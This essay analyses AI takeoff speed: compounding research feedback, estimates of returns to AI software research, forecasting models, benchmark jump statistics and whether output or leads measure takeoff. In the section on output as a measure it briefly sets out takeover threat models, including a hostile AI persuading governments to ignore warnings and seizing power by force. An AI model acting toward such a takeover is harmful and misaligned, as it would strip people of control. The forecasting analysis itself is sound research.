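In the NanoGPT speedrun, many small improvements compounded into a large speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% each. The gains also got smaller over time. Going by the record times, the first nine improvements supplied about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the other 73 averaged about 2.4% each.

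### When each step brings the next one sooner

Suppose every step raises AI ability by 5%, and the better AI shortens the wait for the next step by 4%. The first step takes one month, the second 0.96 months, the third 0.92 months, and so on. The time taken by n steps is

1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … + 0.96ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.96ⁿ) / 0.04

As n grows, 0.96ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches 1/0.04, or 25 months. Even a million steps would therefore take less than 25 months.

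| Ability compared with the start | Steps | Time if waits shorten by 4% | Time if every wait is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 47 | 21.4 months | 3.9 years |
| 100 times | 94 | 24.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 142 | 24.9 months | 11.8 years |

The first tenfold gain in ability takes 21 months, the second takes three months and the third takes two weeks. Yet no step is a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Each step takes only 4% less time than the one before, a difference of about a day at the start. These differences add up, so ability rises a hundredfold almost six years sooner than it would have at the starting pace.

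If world output had been growing slowly and then rose in line with this ability, it would double in 11 months without first doubling over a complete four-year interval. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though no step was larger than 5%.

### When the acceleration dies out

Each step may also use up an easy idea and leave harder ones. Progress then accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it down.

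| Each step makes the next one harder by | Change in each wait | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% shorter | 21 months | 3 months |
| 3% | 1.1% shorter | 37 months | 22 months |
| 4.2% | None | 47 months | 47 months |
| 6% | 1.8% longer | 73 months | 165 months |

With no change in the waits, growth is exponential. In the last row, AI still helps with every step, but progress slows down anyway.

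The difficulty added by each step could also start small and grow. Suppose the first step makes the next one 0.1% harder, the second makes the next 0.2% harder, the third 0.3%, and so on. The waits shorten until the 42nd step, which takes 13 days. After that, the added difficulty outweighs the help from better AI. By the time ability reaches about 57 times its starting level, the wait is back to a month and getting longer. Someone watching at the fastest point would have seen two years of unbroken acceleration, and could not have told from the pace alone that it was about to end.

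*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such an episode a growth spurt and describes two ways it could happen. AI might improve only one of two procedures that training requires. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free would only halve the total. Or a procedure might be close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

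Shrinking steps can slow the process greatly even if they don't stop it. Suppose the first step is 5% and later ones shrink with the exponent of −0.573 that Erdil and Sevilla found for AI benchmarks. If smaller steps also shorten the wait by proportionally less, the total time rises from 25 months to about 60 years. The exponent comes from changes in log-odds and may not apply to general ability, but the example shows that a forecaster can't ignore the sizes of improvements just because the waits are shortening.

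### The returns to research

Models of research feedback usually summarise these opposing effects in one number, r. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r for research on AI software.

In their model, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They count software as doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

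Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software doubles the research workforce, and the total research so far is 100 units.

| r | Research needed for the next two doublings of software | Time for the second doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 units, then 1,200 | Twice as long |
| 1 | 100 units, then 200 | The same |
| 2 | 41 units, then 59 | 29% shorter |

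When r is 1, the second doubling needs twice as much research, but the workforce is also twice as large, so it takes the same time as the first. When r is above 1, progress accelerates because the workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed. Progress slows if r is below 1, even if AI automates all research. Automation therefore doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 would unquestionably follow from a machine able to design better machines.

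The table assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and compete for computers. Davidson and Houlden therefore use

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their middle values are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, which make each doubling 3.4% shorter than the last. A lower p makes the acceleration gentler, but whether progress accelerates at all depends only on r.

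Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". This use of "foom" is broader than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require one system to pull ahead of all others.

#### Why fixed computing power lowers r

In the past, the number of AI researchers and their computing power grew together, so some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers came from extra computing power. That progress would not have happened if only the number of researchers had grown. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate from computer vision and adjust it in five steps.

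| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

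The two adjustments for fixed computing power lower r from 4 to 1.7. The first accounts for the limited number of experiments. The second accounts for losing the easy discoveries that come when each larger generation of hardware opens up algorithms nobody had tried at that size.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case in which improving algorithms beyond a level set by the available computing power is useless until developers get more chips. But researchers may have favoured algorithms for large machines because they expected to get larger ones. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for methods that used it better.

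The result depends heavily on these large adjustments. Without the increase from 1.4 to 2.8, the same later steps would give a final r of about 0.6, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden allow for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models, although many of them give a substantial chance that r is above 1.

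### From partial automation to full automation

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy modeled the period before AI could do all research. His model's main inputs were the computing power needed to train AGI, the growth of spending on chips and research, and the amount of research that weaker AI could automate. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to when it could perform all of them.

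Davidson's best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, crossing this gap takes almost six years, but at a hundredfold a year it takes two. He expected growth to be faster than fivefold and thought it could reach a hundredfold as spending rose and AI took over research tasks. In his simulations, this automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

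Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% chance to a takeoff of under one year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten. Even if progress had no sudden kinks, he put the chance of a takeoff under one year at about 15%. The results depended heavily on how much computation it takes to build AGI. His middle estimate was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and lowering it to about 10³¹ raised the chance of a takeoff under one year to 40%. These figures predate the coding agents that laboratories now use in their research, so they are mainly of historical interest.

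### Models of a software-only feedback

In 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that AI could set off accelerating progress by improving software alone, with no new chips. They focused on whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden then estimated how fast this progress would be and how long it would last.

Their simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The copies do 900 times as much mental work, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8, because experiments still need computing power. Software has recently been doubling about every three months, so at 8 times that pace the first doubling would take about 11 days. They also assume that software can improve only up to a limit, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, and that r falls steadily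 to zero as software approaches it.

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of it happening within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

With the middle value of every input, their formula gives a fast first year because of the initial eightfold speed-up, not the acceleration that follows. Software doubles about 26 times that year, equivalent to 6.5 years of recent software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this counts as a little over three years of AI progress. If software kept its initial pace of one doubling every 11 days, it would double 32 times. The feedback shortens the doubling time by at most 14% before r falls below 1, and by the end of the year progress is slower than at the start.

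The assumed limit matters just as much. Without it, r would stay at 1.2, and the shrinking doubling times would add up to only 11 months, as the waits in the earlier example added up to 25. Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit by comparing AI training with human learning and then judging how much better than a brain a learning system could be, which they acknowledge involves a fair amount of guesswork.

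Weaker AI might also find many of the easy improvements before the simulation begins. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, and another in which developers have to shorten their training runs to keep up with faster research. Neither changed the broad result. Ege Erdil, who co-developed the model of record improvements, and Matthew Barnett expect the feedback to end much sooner. They doubt it would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

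#### The AI Futures forecasts

For the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures group estimated how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without AI assistance, then how much AI would speed them up. They expected a fivefold speed-up once AI matched the best human coders, and a much larger one once it could outperform the best researchers. Their median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden calculate that this forecast fits about six years of progress into eight months, and that their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of even faster progress.

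The group has released a newer model whose users can choose their own inputs. Todd reported in 2026 that, with Kokotajlo's median inputs, takeoff comes about two years after AI has made research labour 1.6 times as productive. He thought AI companies had probably just reached that point.

### What random large improvements would change

Davidson's 2023 model, the Davidson–Houlden model and the one by Cunningham and colleagues all treat progress as smooth. Davidson and Houlden run many simulations with different inputs, but within each simulation software follows a smooth curve. They point out that this leads them to underestimate the chance of extreme results in both directions, since AI might discover an entirely new approach or the current one might stop working.

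Suppose the steps in the example with 5% improvements vary randomly around the same average, as widely as improvements on AI benchmarks did in Erdil and Sevilla's fit. A larger step then shortens the next wait by more. The total time averages 26 months instead of 25, with a standard deviation of about five months. Ordinary variation in step size therefore makes the date less certain but hardly changes the average speed.

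A rare jump could matter much more if it came early. In this version, a step 100 times the median multiplies ability by about 15. If it came in the fifth month, it would cut the remaining 20 months to about two, because it would speed up every later step. The same jump in the 24th month could save only a few weeks.

Over 100 steps, the chance of such a jump is about 0.1% under the lognormal model, but 15% with the heaviest of the power-law tails considered earlier. A smooth model is therefore a reasonable approximation if the tail is thin, but could miss a substantial risk if the tail is heavy.

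### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
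- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if their product is above 1.

For the first, they use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use data on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep growth from slowing, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

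The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by a little under half instead of doubling it.

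#### How firm the result is

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from an informal survey, and an earlier METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down even though they believed the tools had sped them up. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true gain at about 1.6-fold. That would be only 3% per point. Because research also needs computing power, Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity makes overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

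The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The next table still assumes that research effort triples each year, but it uses different estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold would be a gain of 9%. If research effort had grown faster, at fivefold a year, with the same threefold growth in efficiency, the threshold would rise above 20%. So the calculation gives some reason to think that the feedback is still too weak, but not a precise estimate of how far it is from the threshold.

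The gain per point may also be rising. In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher surveyed reported a twofold gain from Opus 4.6. Two months later, the average reported gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold. Mythos Preview gained eight points on Anthropic's index, so that doubling works out to 9% per point. On the public index it gained an estimated five points, which makes it 15% per point, at the threshold. Two small surveys that averaged responses differently can't establish a trend, but if the staff's estimates are taken at face value, the gap between a gain that is too weak and one that is strong enough is small.

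A second method uses spending shares instead of surveys. Under fairly general assumptions, a 1% improvement in an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) derives this rule for machines in research. If machines take 20% of a research budget, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 2%. Cunningham and colleagues combine the rule with an older estimate of how far a more capable model can replace extra copies. By their estimate, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, but nobody outside the laboratories knows what share they spend now.

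Revenue creates a second feedback: better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, which are used to produce better AI. This feedback is slower than the software one because companies have to build data centres. If the software feedback has about 56% of the strength it needs, each ECI point would have to raise a developer's budget by about 7% for the revenue feedback to supply the rest. Revenue at AI companies has been growing roughly threefold a year, which would be about 8% per point if capability explained all of it. But some of that growth must come from wider adoption of existing abilities, and much of the money that developers spend comes from investors.

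#### What the laboratories report

AI labs have published many signs that AI is doing more of their work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. They also compared AI's decisions with those of human researchers during AI projects. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

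OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

These figures mostly measure use, not the speed of AI progress. Companies wouldn't spend so much on agents unless they found them valuable. But if research effort is growing much faster than before and algorithms are still improving at the same rate, each unit of effort is producing less progress. Eight times as many lines of code would be strong evidence of acceleration only if models were also improving much faster than they did in 2024.

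Tests of agents working alone suggest that they soon run out of easy gains. METR had six models continue the NanoGPT speedrun from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. Once it has picked those, spending more on the same robot doesn't help, but a taller robot could reach more apples.

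Researchers know least about how much each new generation of AI extends that reach. Two of the economists behind the calculation called an earlier version of it "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They did not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

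## The assumptions that lead from benchmark records to takeoff speed

Because research feedback could make takeoff fast without any large jump, evidence about the sizes of improvements bears on only one kind of fast takeoff. Even for that kind, "large improvements are rare on benchmarks" does not lead directly to "a sudden takeoff is unlikely". The inference needs five assumptions:

1. Benchmarks stand for general ability.
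2. The sizes of improvements keep the same distribution when AI does the research.
3. Ability turns smoothly into effects on the world.
4. Economic output shows how takeoff is going.
5. A jump is what gives one project a large lead.

If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. But that would not make a sudden takeoff 67% likely, because some of the assumptions could fail in ways that make takeoff more gradual. So for each assumption, we need to know whether a sudden takeoff becomes more or less likely if that assumption is false.

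### From benchmarks to general ability

Most benchmarks test a narrow skill. Davidson's 2023 model, set out in the *Takeoff speeds report*, uses a much broader measure: the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, weighted by what people earned from each task in 2020. Davidson acknowledges that this share is hard to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more practical substitute. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, it covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that ability estimated by the index's method rose in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no data on dates or computing power. This is some evidence that general ability improves more evenly than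 single benchmarks do.

Combining benchmarks would smooth progress even if each benchmark were erratic. Suppose that an index averages 37 benchmarks, that the surprises on each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is

1/37 + (36/37) × 0.2 = 0.22

so its standard deviation is 0.47. The average varies a little less than half as much as one benchmark. The next table shows how often the average would have a surprise of two units, which occurs about once in 44 results on a single benchmark.

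| Correlation between benchmarks | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a two-unit surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | Practically zero |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 1 in 93,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 in 380 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 in 77 |

Adding more benchmarks would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of 0.45, because averaging removes only the surprises that benchmarks do not share.

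The correlation also doesn't show whether the shared surprises are frequent and small or rare and large. The table is based on a normal distribution, in which small surprises are common and large ones are very rare. Suppose instead that 49 releases out of 50 have no shared surprise, and in the other one a new training method raises every score by 3.2 standard deviations. The correlation is still 0.2, but the index now jumps once in 50 releases. Reasoning models are a real example of a shared cause, since they raised the trends in several measures at about the same time.

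Epoch AI's method of building the index can add small jumps. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different levels of "thinking" effort or different providers, the index takes the highest. If a model has five scores that differ only by chance, the highest is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the model's true level. A new model that testers try in many configurations will therefore look slightly better than an equally strong model they tried once. To check its results, *Frontier Lag* replaced the ECI with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and two of its findings kept the same direction. This suggests that the indices rank models in broadly the same order, but not that they would show jumps of the same size.

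If benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability, their records could overstate or understate how suddenly it improves. Jumps that come from tuning a system for one test make AI progress look more sudden than it is. A cause shared by many abilities, or an important ability that no benchmark covers, could make general ability jump more often than the records suggest.

### When AI does the research

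Erdil and Sevilla fitted their model to results from before November 2021, when AI did little of the research. To apply it to takeoff, we have to assume that improvements found by AI systems would vary in size as much as those found by people. The forecast is very sensitive to this assumption. In the table, the middle row is the fitted model, and the other two rows keep the same median improvement but change the spread.

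| One standard deviation is a factor of | More than 10 times the median | More than 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 66 billion |
| 2.9 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 900 |

AI could plausibly make typical improvements smaller or larger. AI systems can run huge numbers of experiments, which might produce a steady supply of small refinements. The agents that METR set to work on the NanoGPT speedrun seem to fit this pattern, since they found some easy gains and then made almost no further progress. But AI might also explore approaches that no human researcher has had the time or background to try, and a few of those might be far better than anything before.

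The best argument for continuity is that AI will take over research gradually. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano answers the argument from self-improving AI by pointing out that a somewhat worse system would already be improving itself, only more slowly. If so, the distribution should change over several generations of AI, and forecasters could refit their models as it did. They could do this only if the generations were far enough apart to collect the data. Erdil and Sevilla had 967 improvements from many years of research and still could not determine what form the decay took.

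Faster research can also make the published records jump even when no single improvement is large. Suppose a developer releases a model every seven weeks, and AI starts producing improvements of the usual size ten times as fast. If the release schedule stays the same, each new model will contain 70 weeks of progress at the old rate. The first would be 63 weeks ahead of the old trend, or a little over a year. Outsiders would see a large jump even though the developer's staff had seen only a series of ordinary improvements.

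### From ability to effects on the world

Even if AI's ability rises smoothly, its effects may not rise smoothly. Suppose a job takes people 1,000 hours and AI can do part of it in almost no time. If AI does 90% of the work, people still need 100 hours for the rest, so the job goes ten times as fast. At 99% they need ten hours, and at 99.9% they need one hour. The speed-up is one divided by the share of the work that people still do.

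| Share of the job that AI does | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 34 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 48 |
| 100% | No limit | 50 |

Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 99% to 99.9% makes the job ten times as fast, though the change looks trivial on a graph of how much AI can do. This is another way a threshold can produce a sudden effect without a large insight. The last column shows that the final few tasks matter much less if AI is only 50 times as fast as people, because the AI's own working time becomes the bottleneck.

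How suddenly work speeds up depends on how AI takes over the last tasks. If AI takes over another ten percentage points of the job each year, the speed-up reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, then shoots up in the tenth. If AI instead halves the remaining human share each year, the speed-up doubles every year, which is very fast growth but has no sudden jump. Both paths are smooth, so a forecast of "smooth progress in automation" doesn't settle whether the effects will be sudden.

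The same arithmetic can be a reason to expect less from AI. *Weak point in most important century full automation*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, accepts that automating almost everything could be very different from automating everything. People could keep some tasks without slowing things down much, but only if the set of tasks were small and limited.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to economic growth. In their model, the tasks that make up production are "weak links": a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. They calculate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated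 no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

In their model, automation then speeds up the search for new ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, and the explosion comes only when the last weak links disappear. The paper is preliminary, and its history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step the economists themselves call heroic. But the gap between the two results shows how much the model's forecast depends on whether any human bottleneck remains.

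#### How slow adoption changes the picture

Slow adoption can also make AI's impact lag behind its capabilities. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact and says either can be faster. Capabilities might improve quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most of the economy. If those barriers come down over several decades, the impact will be gradual.

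But adoption may take less time for more advanced systems, which can do more of the work of integrating themselves into a business. Suppose three generations of AI appear in years 0, 4 and 8, and take eight, five and two years to come into wide use. Their effects then arrive in years 8, 9 and 10. Eight years of progress reaches the economy within two years, although neither the abilities nor the delays changed abruptly.

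Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that faster deployment is no reason to expect a sudden takeoff, because a somewhat weaker AGI would take an intermediate time to deploy. In the example, the middle generation has an intermediate delay, but the effects still arrive close together. His argument therefore rules out a jump from very slow to instant adoption, but not a rapid accumulation of effects.

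In Davidson's most extreme case, regulation blocks almost all economic effects of AI until a hostile AGI takes power by force. The impact would then be completely sudden, even if AI's abilities had developed gradually.

### Whether output is the right measure

Christiano's test measures AI's influence through world output, but AI could gain decisive influence without first producing many goods and services.

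This is the main objection of Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thinks forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come years before growth in output accelerates, or years after it. He gives several reasons why it could come first:

- To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. One very capable system could control a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.
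- New factories and products take years to build, while a political or military takeover can be quicker.
- A hostile AI might only need to persuade governments to go on ignoring the few people who warn about it.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the market.

His historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 it was already very hard to change which societies would dominate.

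One reader replied that growth had already started to accelerate by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while the world's population grew by only 0.18% a year in the later period. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth will probably speed up there first. He still thought the decisive changes came early in the acceleration. The example is also loose, since it involves many states over two centuries.

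Kokotajlo describes a case in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. A government pools its country's computers and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, although the decisive event came with little warning. A takeoff could also count as fast despite long warning. If new technology takes years to spread, growth might jump from 3% a year to 300% long after weaker AI systems had alerted everyone.

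Output can also understate progress when AI can make only some of the things people buy. Suppose those things account for half of spending. If AI makes them ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much of the old basket of goods. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the money buys about twice as much, so the further thousandfold drop in price raises the total by only about 10%.

#### The case for Christiano's measure

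Output does have advantages over the alternatives. Davidson points out that it tends to rise with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilization. It has also grown steadily enough that a large acceleration with no other obvious cause would probably be due to AI. World growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and its five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974.

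World output also has a long historical record for comparison. Davidson divides each doubling time of world output by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then eight, then two, the ratios are 3 and 4. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less slow takeoff. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 2.7, and the five since then have all been below 2. For the transition to advanced AI, his best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, but he saw more than a 20% chance of a ratio above 8.

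Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast under this test also depends on how quickly AI output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about as much as people do. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, so the economy has already doubled and the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people. With human output growing at 3% a year, total output has risen by only about two-thirds in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

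A modest difference in the growth of AI output can therefore change the verdict, even though neither case contains a jump.

Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are smaller AI failures to learn from, whether the leading systems differ, and how many projects are near the front. These conditions are closer to what people want to know, but he accepts that they don't provide a precise test. Davidson compromises by reporting economic output alongside measures of ability, because economic signs may appear only after dangerous abilities exist.

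Inferring takeoff speed from benchmark records could falsely reassure people. Even if output grows gradually, as forecast, they may not have years to respond.

### Whether a jump gives one project a lead

If large leads come only from large jumps, and large jumps are rare, one project is unlikely to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

GPT-4 was the leading public model for about a year, but by The Decoder's count, the median time in the lead since February 2024 is about seven weeks. On Epoch AI's cyber index, even Claude Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, which came out at around the same time, and the error ranges overlap. These figures suggest that rivals can catch up after a jump of the size seen so far.

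But they could understate the lead that matters. If a company replaces its own leading model three times at seven-week intervals, the company stays ahead throughout, even though each model leads only briefly. Public releases also reveal little about the systems developers keep for themselves. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and a company whose AI was speeding up its research would have a strong reason to keep the best version private.

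A short lead in calendar time can also become a large lead in ability, without any jump. In the earlier example, each step improves AI by 5% and shortens the wait for the next step by 4%. If a rival follows the same path two months behind, the leader is about 10% more capable at the start. When the leader reaches 100 times its starting ability, the rival is at about 15 times that same starting level, so the leader is more than six times as capable. The gap would be smaller if rivals could copy the leader's discoveries as they appeared.

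The same is true of the lag between the leading companies' models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That lag indicates how long only a few firms have a new ability. If open-weight models are six months behind and ability doubles every four months, the leading models are 2.8 times as capable. If ability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. A lag that seems harmless today could therefore become decisive if progress sped up, even if the lag stayed the same length.

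A large jump doesn't guarantee a lasting lead, because other projects might copy it quickly, which would also make it less dangerous. A project could also gain a lasting lead through ordinary-sized improvements if it kept them secret and used them to speed up its own research.

| Assumption | Which way the conclusion moves if it fails | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks stand for general ability | More gradual if jumps are confined to single tests; more sudden if one cause raises many abilities together | Moderate: combined indices rise fairly steadily, but reasoning models changed several trends at once |
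| Improvements keep the same distribution when AI does the research | More sudden if their sizes vary more; more gradual if AI mostly finds small refinements | Weak: the fitted data end in 2021 |
| Ability turns smoothly into effects | More sudden if the last human bottlenecks disappear quickly; more gradual if adoption stays slow | Mixed: bottlenecks limited past automation, but nobody has observed nearly complete automation |
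| Output shows how takeoff is going | Less warning if decisive events come before growth; more warning if growth comes late | Disputed: output has a long record but may lag behind dangerous abilities |
| A jump gives one project a lead | Less risk from a jump if rivals catch up quickly; more risk without a jump if a small lead compounds | Moderate for public models, which lead only briefly; weak for unreleased systems |

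## What evidence would tell sudden from gradual progress

An observation helps settle whether takeoff will be sudden or gradual only if it is more likely under one view than the other. The strength of the evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other. If an event has a 60% chance under a sudden takeoff and a 20% chance under a gradual one, observing it favours a sudden takeoff by 3 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then give a sudden takeoff a 75% chance.

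### Large jumps and calm histories

We can use Erdil and Sevilla's coefficients to calculate such ratios for very large improvements. These are our own calculations, not published results. We compare the fitted lognormal with the heaviest tail considered earlier, a power law with an exponent of 1 beyond ten times the median.

| Observation | Chance under the lognormal | Chance under the power-law tail | Which tail it favours |
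|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hundredfold jump in 100 records | 0.1% | 15% | Heavy, about 150 to 1 |
| None in 100 records | 99.9% | 85% | Thin, 1.2 to 1 |
| None in 1,850 records | 98% | 5% | Thin, 20 to 1 |

A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that improvement sizes have a heavy tail should raise that to 97% after one hundredfold jump, but lower it only to 17.5% after 100 records without such a jump.

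The 150 to 1 ratio assumes the jump is real. Suppose leaked answers or faulty scoring have a 1% chance of producing an apparent hundredfold jump somewhere in 100 records, whichever tail is right. The ratio then falls to about 15 to 1. Anyone who sees such a jump should therefore check the test before revising their view of AI.

A benchmark with a new record every four months would take over 600 years to reach 1,850 records. If all 435 benchmarks in Erdil and Sevilla's data had new records at that rate, together they would reach 1,850 in about 17 months. But one new method can set records on many benchmarks at once, so these would amount to far fewer independent observations.

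We would get an answer sooner by looking at smaller jumps. If none of the 967 improvements in the fit was more than 50 times the median, that alone would favour the lognormal over this power-law tail by about 20 to 1. Hanson's citation test could use even more data, though citations may not reflect the sizes of advances.

A long history without large jumps can therefore be strong evidence against the most extreme tail. It is much weaker evidence against a tail with an exponent of 2, where reaching odds of 20 to 1 against would take almost 20,000 records without a hundredfold jump. Such a history also can't show that improvements will keep the same distribution once AI does the research, or rule out a fast takeoff made up of ordinary improvements. Forecasters need other evidence to assess those possibilities.

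### Whether progress returns to trend after a jump

After a jump, progress can return to the old trend line, continue above it at the old slope, or climb more steeply. If it returns to the old line, the jump only brought forward progress that was coming anyway. If it continues in parallel, the gain was lasting but happened once. If it climbs more steeply, forecasts from the old trend will be too low by a larger amount each month, which is what we would expect if AI were speeding up AI research.

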